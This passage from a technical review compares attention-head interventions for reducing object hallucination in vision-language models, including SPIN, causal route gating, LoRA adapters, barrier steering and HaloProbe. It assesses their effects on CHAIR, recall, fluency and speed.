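| Model | Images | Unmodified | Rule | Retrained heads | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
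| LLaVA-1.5-7B | COCO | 51.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 | 50.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | NoCaps | 43.2 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 44.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | COCO | 40.6 | 35.2 | 32.0 | 35.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | NoCaps | 57.4 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 46.2 |

The heads were found using COCO training images, so the NoCaps results show that the list also works for objects that weren't used to find it. But in LLaVA-1.5, the rule reduced the number of captions with false objects by 43% on COCO and only 18% on NoCaps. In MiniGPT-4, it did no better than OPERA, which doesn't select heads.

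The gains were also smaller in most of the larger models. CHAIR_S fell from 48.6 to 38.8 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 28.4 to 22.6 in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, from 38.0 to 34.8 in Chameleon-30B and from 23.2 to 20.4 in LLaVA-1.6-34B. With 500 captions, a drop of about three points could be due to chance.

On MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions that combine abilities such as reading text and judging positions, the rule raised the total score from 31.4 to 34.3 in LLaVA-1.5 and from 22.2 to 23.8 in MiniGPT-4. LLaVA-1.5 gained 4.2 points on reading text and 5.5 on spatial questions, but it gained 3.8 and 6.1 with OPERA, so the improvement isn't specific to hallucination heads. The mathematics scores are too coarse to interpret. LLaVA-1.5's are all 3.8, 7.7 or 11.5, which are 1/26, 2/26 and 3/26 as percentages, so a single question seems to be worth almost four points.

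Yang and colleagues suggest that cutting text attention worked for them, and raising image attention didn't, because the text vectors point in directions that no combination of image vectors can reproduce. As evidence, they report a projection distance of 15,688 from text to image and 3,636 from image to text. These numbers don't support the explanation, because the formula behind them gives the size of the part that the other set of vectors *can* reproduce, and this size also grows with the length of the vectors.

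### Retraining the hallucination heads

The rule has to read attention weights at every step, which rules out fast implementations such as FlashAttention that never store them. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained the heads to attend less to text, using the loss

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[-\log P_M(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})+\lambda\sum_{h}\log A_h^{\text{text}}\Bigr],\qquad \lambda=2.$$

The first term is the usual next-word prediction term. In the second, $A_h^{\text{text}}$ is the share of attention that hallucination head $h$ puts on text. Training updates only these heads (30 in LLaVA-1.5 and 20 in MiniGPT-4) and the layer that produces the word scores. For LLaVA-1.5, 200 training steps were enough, using less than 3% of the computation that the original instruction tuning took.

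Because the penalty is logarithmic, halving a head's text attention lowers the loss by 1.39 whether the share falls from 0.80 to 0.40 or from 0.02 to 0.01. Halving it in all 30 heads lowers the loss by about 42 per word, while raising the probability of the correct word from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only 0.69. As written, the loss rewards cutting text attention far more than predicting the right word. The short training and the untouched heads probably keep this from damaging the model's language. Three students rated the quality of 500 captions from each version on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings were 3.99 for the original model, 4.01 after retraining and 3.85 with the rule.

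The loss does not direct the freed attention to the image, so a head could move it to the system tokens instead. Yang and colleagues show two examples in which the top hallucination head did attend more to the image after training.

They also compared different choices of what to train in LLaVA-1.5.

| Trained part | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 51.8 | 13.3 |
| all parameters | 56.3 | 15.6 |
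| 30 random heads | 54.4 | 15.7 |
| 30 hallucination heads | 35.0 | 8.7 |

Training all parameters also changes the hallucination heads, but it made the captions slightly worse, probably because the rest of the network can then lower the training loss in other ways. The comparison is fair only if every run had the same penalty on text attention. It also uses only one set of random heads, drawn without matching the layers of the hallucination heads.

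### Choosing heads anew for each token

SPIN needs no list of heads. Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*, rank the heads in each layer by their attention to the image and weaken the lowest-ranked ones. They repeat this for each "query", by which they mean the text token that the model is processing, not the user's question. The suppressed heads can therefore change from one word to the next. The layer's output becomes

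$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}m_h\,\text{head}_h\,W_O^{(h)},\qquad m_h=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest-ranked heads}\\ \alpha & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=0$, SPIN removes the low-ranked heads completely, including anything they read from the image. Yang and colleagues' rule leaves that part in place.

The published formula ranks heads by the sum of their image scores before the softmax, so a head can rank high even if it puts little of its attention on the image. Suppose one head gives every image token a score of 2 and every text token a score of 6, while another gives them 1 and −3. The first head ranks higher, but with equal numbers of image and text tokens, it puts 2% of its attention on the image and the second puts 98%.

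Sarkar and colleagues tune the share of suppressed heads, the layers and $\alpha$ for each model and task. The table shows some of their settings for captions.

| Model | Heads suppressed | Layers | Output kept | CHAIR_S | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5% | all | 8% | 44.4 → 26.4 | 77.8 → 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5% | all | 1% | 44.4 → 16.6 | 77.8 → 74.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10% | first 16 | 0 | 41.4 → 30.6 | 78.9 → 79.6 |
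| MiniGPT-4 | 18% | first 16 | 0 | 31.4 → 21.0 | 70.6 → 68.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 30% | first 20 | 8% | 46.2 → 29.6 | 76.5 → 78.0 |
| Shikra | 40% | all | 0 | 55.2 → 30.6 | 75.4 → 75.4 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 5% of the heads is one or two per layer. Keeping 1% of their output instead of 8% lowers CHAIR_S by another ten points, which is surprisingly large for such a small change. Either some of these heads have very large outputs, or small changes add up over the 32 layers.

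On POPE, Sarkar and colleagues suppress 20% of the heads in the same model, and its average F1 rises from 84.3 to 87.5. The best share of heads to suppress therefore depends on the task, although SPIN picks the individual heads automatically.

Low image attention is a weak reason to suppress a head. SPIN would often silence heads like head 4 in layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5, which relies on text without promoting false objects. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the problematic heads are mostly in early layers, while Yang and colleagues found hallucination heads in the middle and late layers. The two methods select heads by different properties, so they may improve captions in different ways.

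SPIN works less reliably outside the original experiments. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* that it lowered CHAIR_S from 47.4 to 26.8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B but only from 31.4 to 30.6 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* reports a much smaller drop for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 51.3 to 47.5 with captions of up to 128 tokens.

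### Different lists for different question formats

Qian and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 relies on different routes for captions and yes/no questions, so they use a separate list of heads for each question format. To build each list, they create a new set of questions in that format about images outside the test set, and compute their text-to-text and image-to-text scores on it. They then multiply head outputs by 0 or 2.

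| Heads | Short answers | Captions | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest text-to-text scores | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| highest text-to-text scores | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| highest image-to-text scores | 10 | 50 | 2 |

For captions, the intervention changes up to 130 of the model's 1,024 heads. CHAIR_S fell from 52.2 to 26.6 and CHAIR_I from 14.6 to 7.2. F1 rose by 2.1 to 2.5 points on POPE and by 5 to 8 points on its multiple-choice version.

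Qian and colleagues reran Yang and colleagues' rule in the same tests. It lowered CHAIR_S to 33.2, did not improve POPE scores, and raised multiple-choice F1 by 3 to 6 points. PAI and a contrastive decoding method raised multiple-choice scores by similar amounts, so that gain doesn't depend on finding the right heads.

Both kinds of head contribute to the improvement on POPE. On the random version, the unmodified model had an F1 of 83.7. Using only the heads with extreme text-to-text scores raised it to 84.9, using only the image-reading heads raised it to 85.2, and the full method raised it to 86.0. Complete silencing isn't essential, since F1 was still 85.5 when the supposedly harmful heads kept 80% of their output. Much of the improvement on POPE therefore comes from amplifying heads.

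The method requires knowing the format in advance. But a conversation may begin with a request for a description and continue with yes/no questions, and a single message can contain both. Anyone using the method would have to switch lists during the conversation or accept one made for the wrong format.

### Separating image and text inside one head

All of these methods can discard something useful, because one head can carry good evidence from the image and a misleading association from the text at the same time. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, edit the two parts separately. A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so it splits exactly:

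$$O_h=O_h^{\text{image}}+O_h^{\text{text}}.$$

They define the effect of each part as the drop in a score $\ell$ when they remove only that part. For captions, $\ell$ is the log probability of the current word. For yes/no questions, it is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

Measuring these effects directly would require two additional runs per head for every word. Cheng and colleagues estimate them all from one run and one gradient calculation. The gradient $G_h$ shows how $\ell$ responds to small changes in the head's output, and the estimates are

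$$\hat\Delta_h^{\text{image}}=G_h\cdot O_h^{\text{image}},\qquad \hat\Delta_h^{\text{text}}=G_h\cdot O_h^{\text{text}}.$$

The approximation is good if $\ell$ changes almost linearly as the part shrinks to zero. It is less reliable when later layers react strongly or when other heads compensate.

Cheng and colleagues edit only heads whose two parts push in opposite directions. In this invented example, the current word is "bench".

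| Head | Effect of image part | Effect of text part | Text part multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | +0.30 | 0 to 0.5 |
| B | +0.03 | −0.10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| C | +0.06 | +0.69 | 1 |
| D | −0.04 | −0.05 | 1 |

In head A, the image speaks against a bench and the text favors it, so the method strongly weakens the text part. Removing it completely would lower the probability of "bench" by about a quarter. In head B, the image favors a bench and the text opposes it, so the method weakens the text part mildly. In both groups, it edits only the heads in which the image part makes up the smallest share of the combined effect,

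$$\text{VRI}_h=\frac{|\hat\Delta_h^{\text{image}}|}{|\hat\Delta_h^{\text{image}}|+|\hat\Delta_h^{\text{text}}|},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This share is 0.06 for head A and 0.23 for head B. About 11 heads per group gave the best captions. The image parts always keep their full strength.

Head C resembles the head in the original bench example, where the image patches also pushed slightly toward "bench". The rule of Yang and colleagues would cut its text attention, but this method leaves it unchanged. Cheng and colleagues don't expect their method to correct errors when image and text share a bias.

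In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 52.8 to 34.2 and CHAIR_I from 15.9 to 11.2, while recall stayed about the same. Qwen-VL-Chat's CHAIR_S fell from 50.2 to 32.4. Each step took 2.27 times as long as in the unmodified model.

An ablation casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. Editing only heads like A lowered CHAIR_S in LLaVA-1.5 to 34.7, and editing only heads like B lowered it to 35.2. But the edit to head B makes the current word more probable. Under greedy decoding, a word that is already the most probable should still be chosen, so these edits should rarely change a caption. They may work because they also alter the internal states used to predict later words, or because the estimated effects have the wrong sign when the method edits many heads at once. Any modest cut to text in a few middle-layer heads might also work about as well, which could be tested by applying the same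 cuts to random heads in those layers.

The method's reported F1 gains of 6 to 8 points for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE start from a low baseline. On the adversarial version, it raised F1 from 77.6 to 83.8, but LLaVA-1.5's developers reported 84.2 for the unmodified model.

### An adapter and a penalty on object words

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (August 2026) combines training with an edit during generation. The 32 heads it targets come from the ablation screen on 200 COCO images and span 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's layers.

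The training uses a low-rank adapter, a small correction added to a weight matrix while the original weights stay fixed:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,\qquad r=8,\quad \alpha=16.$$

$A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, so there are few values to train. The correction applies only to the queries, keys and values of the 32 heads. Each training example pairs a human-written caption from COCO with a caption in which the model named an object that isn't in the image. The objective, a form of direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the human caption relative to the other. Because COCO's captions are short, training also shortens the model's output.

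The second component is a penalty on object words. At each step, $g$ is the average share of attention that the 32 heads put on the image. If $g$ is below 0.08, the score of every word in a list of COCO objects changes by

$$\lambda\,(g-0.08),\qquad \lambda=10.$$

At $g=0.05$, the score drops by 0.3, which cuts the odds of an object word relative to any other kind of word by 26%. The largest possible drop is 0.8, which cuts those odds by 55%. All object words get the same penalty, so it makes the model more likely to write something other than an object but can't make it choose "phone" over "bench".

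The table gives the results on 400 new COCO images.

| Version | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 37.0 | 15.6 | 61.1 |
| penalty only | 31.0 | 14.1 | 62.1 |
| adapter only | 26.5 | 10.4 | 27.6 |
| both | 23.0 | 9.6 | 29.6 |

When the penalty is used without the adapter, its effect on CHAIR_I could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The adapter has a clear effect on both measures, but it cuts the captions to less than half their length.

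#### Two scores for the selected-head adapter

The study compared the selected-head adapter with one for layer-matched random heads on 200 images separate from the main 400. The selected-head adapter had a CHAIR_S of 10.0% on these images, but 26.5% on the main set. The random-head adapter scored 40.0% on the 200 images, no better than the unmodified model.

The difference between 10.0% and 26.5% is more than five standard errors, so ordinary variation between images can't explain it. The 200 images don't seem easier either, since the unmodified model did about as well on them as on the main 400. The study doesn't explain the discrepancy.

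Different settings or a different training run are more likely causes. With the adapter alone, CHAIR_S also varied oddly with the token limit, from 22.3% at 64 tokens to 26.5% at 80 and back to 22.3% at 128. Under greedy decoding, raising the limit only adds words to the end of a caption, so it can't remove a false object. These results therefore can't all come from one adapter with the same decoding settings. In a separate check on 200 images, the adapter with the penalty scored 24% to 26%, which also makes the 10.0% look unusual.

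If the true score of the selected-head adapter is about 26%, its advantage over the random one is about 14 points instead of 30. Chance would still not easily produce a gap that large. But the screen kept the heads whose removal most changed the probability of false words, without subtracting their effect on true words. These heads may strongly influence everything the model writes, including when it stops. Training them could then shorten captions much more than training random heads. A better control would use heads with an equally large effect on true words and compare captions of the same length.

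### Fixed lists and selection at each step

Sarkar et al. and Cheng et al. choose heads for each token, while the other methods use a list fixed in advance. Absolute scores are hard to compare across all these methods because the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B scores differently in each test. But several of the teams also ran PAI, which raises image attention without selecting individual heads, so it can serve as a common reference for CHAIR_S.

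| Method | Choice of heads | Unmodified | PAI | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' rule, rerun by Qian and colleagues | fixed | 52.2 | 28.8 | 33.2 |
| Qian and colleagues | fixed for each format | 52.2 | 28.8 | 26.6 |
| SPIN, keeping 8% of output | each token | 44.4 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Causal Route Gating | each token | 52.8 | 39.1 | 34.2 |

The two methods that choose heads at each step beat PAI by 0.8 and 4.9 points, and the better of the fixed-list methods beats it by 2.2. These differences are too small, and the edits too different, to show that either kind of selection is better. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, though, careful selection has improved only modestly on raising image attention almost everywhere.

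SPIN's choice of heads may also vary little from step to step. If the same one or two heads in a layer almost always attend least to the image, SPIN will suppress them at nearly every step. Counting how often it picks each head would show whether this happens. Researchers could then apply the same suppression to the most frequently picked heads at every step and compare the captions with SPIN's, so that only the selection differs.

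A fixed list of heads requires labeled examples from the intended model and task, but then adds little computation to each step. SPIN avoids the search for heads but still needs tuning for each model. Causal Route Gating can respond to the word the model is about to write, but it requires a gradient calculation for every token.

### Editing during generation or retraining

Editing heads during generation leaves the weights unchanged and is easy to switch off. Retraining takes work at the start, but the model can then run at its normal speed with standard software. In Yang and colleagues' COCO tests, editing during generation worked better for LLaVA-1.5, while retraining worked better for MiniGPT-4.

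Retraining can also reduce hallucination without first choosing specific heads. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on 21,500 examples based on Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. In one version, they multiplied each head's output by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 during training, so that the model would spread image reading over more heads. They also trained this version only on the half of the words whose scores depended most on the image, which they identified by replacing the image with random noise. The table gives CHAIR_S with beam search.

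| Model | Unmodified | SPIN | Ordinary fine-tuning | With noise and selected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.4 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 20.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 42.8 | 29.4 | 28.6 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.4 | 30.6 | 28.2 | 26.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as SPIN in the LLaVA models and slightly better in Qwen2.5-VL. By contrast, CHAIR_S rose from 51.8 to 56.3 when Yang and colleagues trained all parameters of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two experiments differed in their data, number of trained parameters and length of training. Any of these could matter as much as the choice of heads, so a study that retrains selected heads needs to compare this with training the whole model on the same examples, using the best settings for each method.

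## What the interventions cost

A caption that mentions eight objects that are in the image and two that aren't has a CHAIR_I of 0.20. If an intervention shortens the caption to four of the correct objects and no false ones, CHAIR_I falls to 0, but the caption loses half of its correct objects. Most teams judge their methods mainly by CHAIR, so a method can seem to succeed by shortening captions.

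F1 catches this case. For a caption with $T$ true and $F$ false objects, and an image that contains $N$ objects, it equals

$$F_1=\frac{2T}{T+F+N}.$$

With ten objects in the image, the first caption has an F1 of 0.80 and the second 0.57. But a caption with seven true objects and no false ones has an F1 of 0.82, so F1 can rise even when the model names fewer true objects. If CHAIR_I drops a lot and F1 stays the same, recall must have fallen, because removing false objects alone would have raised F1.

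### Shorter captions and lower recall

The trained adapter and object-word penalty from *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* cut the average caption from 61 words to 30 and object recall from 0.78 to 0.70. If precision is 1 − CHAIR_I, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.79. The captions lost half their words but only about a tenth of the true objects they named, so much of the lost text was probably repetition or detail about where things are and what they look like, which neither CHAIR nor recall measures.

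The same study compared several methods, including visual contrastive decoding (VCD), at equal limits on generated tokens. VCD favors words that are more probable with the real image than with a noisy copy. Each cell gives CHAIR_S, CHAIR_I and the average number of words.

| Token limit | Unmodified | SPIN | VCD | Adapter and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0 / 10.7 / 50 | 30.3 / 12.2 / 49 | 29.0 / 13.0 / 49 | 21.5 / 9.1 / 28 |
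| 80 | 36.5 / 13.8 / 61 | 36.8 / 14.2 / 58 | 38.5 / 14.8 / 60 | 23.0 / 9.6 / 30 |
| 128 | 51.3 / 17.9 / 84 | 47.5 / 17.9 / 78 | 51.0 / 19.5 / 84 | 21.5 / 9.2 / 44 |

Neither SPIN nor VCD shows a consistent gain. SPIN improves only at 128 tokens, where the gain is small enough to be due to chance and its captions are also six words shorter.

Captions can differ in length even under the same token limit. At 64 tokens, the adapter's captions have 28 words and the unmodified model's have 50. The adapter's relative advantage on CHAIR_S grows from 23% at 64 tokens to 58% at 128, which the study attributes to the unmodified model's captions becoming less grounded in the image. But the gap would also widen if the unmodified model kept writing up to the limit and the model with the adapter stopped early.

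In the same results, the adapter's captions at the 128-token limit average 44 words, close to the 50-word average of the unmodified captions at 64 tokens. Between these two, CHAIR_S differs by 6.5 points instead of 30, and the difference in CHAIR_I could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because a caption cut off partway differs from one that ended on its own. Even so, most of the large gain at 128 tokens seems to come from shorter captions.

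Other methods also make models leave out objects that are in the image. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, measured recall under greedy decoding for PAI, SPIN and their own method, barrier steering. Barrier steering shifts the model's hidden state whenever the average pre-softmax attention score for the image tokens drops below a threshold.

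| Model | Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | unmodified | 47.8 | 13.0 | 78.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | PAI | 44.3 | 12.6 | 75.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SPIN | 43.2 | 14.4 | 73.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | barrier steering | 40.0 | 10.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | unmodified | 46.6 | 12.5 | 75.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | PAI | 49.0 | 12.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | SPIN | 31.0 | 8.7 | 72.4 |
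| Qwen-VL-Chat | barrier steering | 40.8 | 11.2 | 77.4 |

In LLaVA-1.5, SPIN lowered recall by five points and still increased the share of object mentions that were false. This may be partly because Jana and colleagues suppressed 20% of the heads, the share that SPIN's developers use for yes/no questions. For captions, the developers suppress only 5%. In Qwen-VL-Chat, SPIN reduced CHAIR_S the most but lowered recall by three points. Barrier steering kept recall within two points of the unmodified model's in both models.

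Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MHSA*, also report modest losses. They trained one network to detect suspicious attention patterns and another to correct them, and applied the correction only when the detector flagged a pattern at an object word. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR_S on Flickr30k fell from 37.5 to 21.0 and recall from 86.6% to 83.3%. On COCO, CHAIR_S fell from 21.0 to 18.0 and recall from 56.4% to 55.1%. F1, which combines recall with 1 − CHAIR_I, rose by about two points on Flickr30k and fell by about one on COCO, where the model made few errors to begin with.

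### When the edit is too strong

The strength of an edit can matter more than the choice of method. Jiang and colleagues varied the factor $\alpha$ in their edit, which raises attention to the image in the middle layers. Each cell gives CHAIR_S and F1.

| $\alpha$ | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 53.0 / 76.7 | 49.8 / 78.2 | 31.8 / 71.1 |
| 0.3 | 41.8 / 77.9 | 44.4 / 78.1 | 28.0 / 70.5 |
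| 0.4 | 41.6 / 78.1 | 44.6 / 77.5 | 27.2 / 71.2 |
| 0.5 | 25.0 / 76.1 | 25.8 / 77.3 | 22.4 / 70.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 / 49.3 | 6.4 / 57.7 | 20.6 / 69.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 / 36.8 | 2.4 / 40.0 | 14.6 / 67.4 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, raising the setting from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly eliminates captions with false objects but ruins the descriptions. If F1 combines recall with 1 − CHAIR_I, recall is about 70% in the unmodified model, 64% at 0.5 and 33% at 0.6. CHAIR_S doesn't measure this loss, and 0.6 has the best CHAIR_S in the table. Jiang and colleagues recommend 0.5, one step below the setting where recall collapses.

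The softmax probably explains part of this sudden change. Suppose every image token has an attention score of 8, the image holds 10% of a head's attention, and the edit adds $8\alpha$ to each image score. Each 0.1 increase in $\alpha$ then multiplies the image's exponential terms by 2.2. The share of attention left for all other tokens, which include the prompt and the sentence so far, is 27% at $\alpha = 0.4$, 14% at 0.5 and 7% at 0.6, so it roughly halves with each step.

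MiniGPT-4 changes much more gradually. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because it has only 32 image tokens, compared with LLaVA's 576. The size of its raw scores could matter just as much, because the edit grows with them. In either case, a strength that works in one model is weak evidence of what will work in another.

At 0.7, 2.4% of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's captions mention false objects, but 26.3% of all its object mentions are false, so a few captions must contain very many false mentions. The model may have repeated the same false object until it reached the length limit.

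Barrier steering is meant to avoid overcorrection by leaving the model alone when it already attends to the image. In one example from Jana and colleagues, steering at every step added a pink cup, two potted plants and a traffic light to a description of a yellow bus, while their selective version did not. But on the adversarial version of POPE, the selective version still intervened most of the time, staying off in only about 16% of the layers it could edit.

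### Repetition and fluency

F1 can stay level while the writing gets worse. At the recommended strength, one of the captions that Jiang and colleagues present as an improvement says twice that a living room is "decorated with a variety of furniture and artwork". Another says twice that a snowboarder is wearing a blue jacket. The original captions of these scenes mention a car and a handbag that aren't there, so the edited ones may still be preferable, but CHAIR and F1 measure only the accuracy of the objects mentioned, not the repetition.

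Zohrabi and colleagues measured repetition directly. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images with greedy decoding, with and without an edit to its attention.

| Average per caption | Unmodified | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| length in tokens | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| different tokens | 53.8 | 49.5 |
| repeated two-token sequences | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| longest repeated stretch, in tokens | 3.2 | 7.0 |

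The edited captions are 5% longer but use 8% fewer distinct tokens. In the worst example, a description of a pan of rice and vegetables turns into an endless loop about "rice pilaf". Such loops alone could account for the longer repeated stretches, because one caption in a hundred with a 400-token repeated stretch would raise the average by four tokens. But that caption would add less than one percentage point to the share of repeated two-token sequences, so milder repetition must be fairly common too.

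Zohrabi and colleagues call the edit only "attention intervention". They don't specify the method or its strength, or report a CHAIR score for it. The experiment therefore shows that editing attention can cause repetition, but not whether PAI, the middle-layer edit or any other method does so at its recommended strength. The strength matters because a model edited past the point of collapse would be expected to repeat itself.

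Jana and colleagues report that PAI raised the share of repeated four-token sequences in a caption of a bathroom from about 0.01 to 0.17. The repetition arose because the model described first the sinks and then the toilets as "on the left side" and "on the right side". This is a single image, picked to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often PAI has this effect.

Cutting attention to text can also hurt fluency. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it lowered the captions' BLEU score, but retraining the hallucination heads instead did not lower the quality ratings.

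### Other tasks

A model also needs its language prior, for example to answer a history or chemistry question that comes with a picture. Jana and colleagues ran four general benchmarks. MME covers perception and reasoning, MMBench has 3,000 multiple-choice questions, and MMMU asks for specialized knowledge in 30 subjects. LLaVA-Bench has 60 open-ended questions, which GPT-4o grades. The table gives the change from the unmodified model.

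| Model | Method | MME | MMBench | MMMU | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VCD | −13 | −0.1 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | PAI | −91 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −3.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SPIN | −98 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | barrier steering | +14 | +0.1 | +1.1 | −3.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | VCD | +52 | −0.1 | +1.2 | −9.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | PAI | +115 | +0.3 | +0.7 | −2.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | SPIN | +16 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −15.0 |
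| Qwen-VL-Chat | barrier steering | +74 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −2.7 |

The interventions barely change the multiple-choice scores. This is reassuring for MMBench, but less so for MMMU, where the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 answers only a third of the questions correctly and its score has little room to fall. On MME, PAI and SPIN lower LLaVA-1.5's score of 1,866 by about 5% but raise Qwen-VL-Chat's, so a loss in one model doesn't predict a loss in another.

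LLaVA-Bench is the only one of the four benchmarks that requires free writing, and every method lowers both models' scores on it. That includes barrier steering, although Jana and colleagues say their method matches or improves results on the general benchmarks. LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, and all the comparisons for one model share the same baseline, which may have scored high by luck. A loss of 15 points is less likely to be chance. It would fit with these edits doing more harm when the model has to write at length than when it picks a lettered answer.

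MME and MMBench both include questions about reading text in images, but Jana and colleagues report only the total scores, so a change in that skill might not show. They expect tasks such as counting and reading text to need more than a general increase in image attention, since the model has to attend to the right spot. Yang and colleagues' rule improved text reading on MM-Vet.

Silencing heads can also make it harder to get general knowledge from a model. After Lietzow and colleagues ablated heads, the models mostly stopped giving an object's usual color when asked for it.

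### Speed

Contrastive methods need a second prediction for each word, made from the text alone or from a distorted image. PAI also needs one, because it subtracts the prediction made without the image. Jana and colleagues estimate that the second prediction roughly halves the speed. In their test of LLaVA-1.5, which wrote one caption at a time on one GPU, barrier steering produced 22.1 tokens per second, or 80% of normal speed. That was about 1.3 times the average speed of the rival methods, which implies that they averaged about 60% of normal speed.

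Yang and colleagues' rule runs the model only once per word, which they say makes it faster than earlier methods. But it can't be used with FlashAttention, because it has to read attention weights. Methods that multiply a head's output by a fixed number don't need the weights, so they should be compatible. Barrier steering should be too, because it calculates the average image score from the current hidden state and a sum of the image keys that it computes once per prompt.

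The correction network of Ding and colleagues is described as "lightweight" but has about 600 million parameters for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 9% as many as the model itself. It is this large because it takes in and puts out one number for each head and image token, 589,824 in all, and has hidden layers of 512 units. The method also reruns the prediction whenever the detector fires, though only at object words.

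### Selecting and editing captions instead

Zohrabi and colleagues argue that reducing hallucination doesn't require changing the model's internals. They use their detector, HaloProbe, in two ways. In the first, the model writes a caption as usual, HaloProbe marks the objects it classifies as hallucinated, and GPT-5 edits the caption. GPT-5 receives only the text, with instructions to remove the marked objects and change as little else as possible.

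In the second, the model samples five continuations of 20 tokens each. HaloProbe picks one, the model continues from there, and the process repeats until the caption ends. The best continuation is the one with the lowest score:

$$S=n_{\text{false}}+s_{\text{false}}-0.1\,(n_{\text{true}}+s_{\text{true}}).$$

The two $n$ terms count the objects that HaloProbe classifies as false and true, and the two $s$ terms add up its confidence in those classifications. Lower scores are better. Without the confidence terms, a continuation with one true object scores −0.1 and beats one with three true objects and one false, which scores 0.7. One false object outweighs nearly ten true ones, so this method also favors saying less.

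| Model | Editing, CHAIR_S | Editing, F1 | Selection, CHAIR_S | Selection, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6 → 17.6 | 75.1 → 75.2 | 52.0 → 25.2 | 74.6 → 76.1 |
| Shikra | 53.0 → 15.6 | 72.4 → 73.4 | 44.2 → 19.6 | 74.5 → 74.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.6 → 11.8 | 69.4 → 70.3 | 31.6 → 10.3 | 69.2 → 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8 → 12.2 | 74.6 → 74.6 | 25.8 → 15.6 | 74.9 → 75.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6 → 16.6 | 74.5 → 75.7 | 34.6 → 15.0 | 73.7 → 74.0 |

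On LLaVA-1.5, editing gives a lower CHAIR_S than the middle-layer edit (25.0) or Yang and colleagues' rule (29.6). Zohrabi and colleagues took those two scores from the original papers, but the comparison is reasonable because the unmodified model scored between 51.6 and 53.0 in all three papers. Editing also roughly halves the number of captions with false objects in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Attention edits have often reduced hallucination much less in newer models.

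The unchanged F1 for LLaVA-1.5 hides a drop in recall. If F1 has its usual definition, recall must have fallen from about 67% to 62% when CHAIR_I fell from 15.2 to 5.2. The middle-layer edit loses about as much at its recommended strength. By the same calculation, selection loses only two or three points of recall, but it leaves in more false objects.

Someone who can send captions to GPT-5 could also send the image and ask for a better description. Deleting marked words probably doesn't require such a strong model, but Zohrabi and colleagues didn't test a smaller one. GPT-5 also cuts more than its instructions allow. In one example, it dropped a remark about a police officer ensuring public safety, even though the remark contained no marked object. Selection needs no second language model, but the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of continuations.

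Per-head attention may matter little for choosing between continuations. HaloProbe lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S to 25.2 with per-head attention and to 26.4 without it. Without it, the detector relies heavily on position and repetition, so it may just treat objects named late as false and choose continuations that name fewer of them.

HaloProbe was also trained on labels that the CHAIR program produced for COCO images, and the same program scored its results on other COCO images. HaloProbe can therefore learn the program's mistakes, such as marking a small object as hallucinated when it is in the image but annotators usually miss it. It would also leave an invented lamp in the caption, because lamps aren't on the list of objects CHAIR checks. Researchers who choose hallucination heads with COCO labels face a similar problem, but a detector trained on thousands of labeled words can fit the errors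 in the labels more closely.

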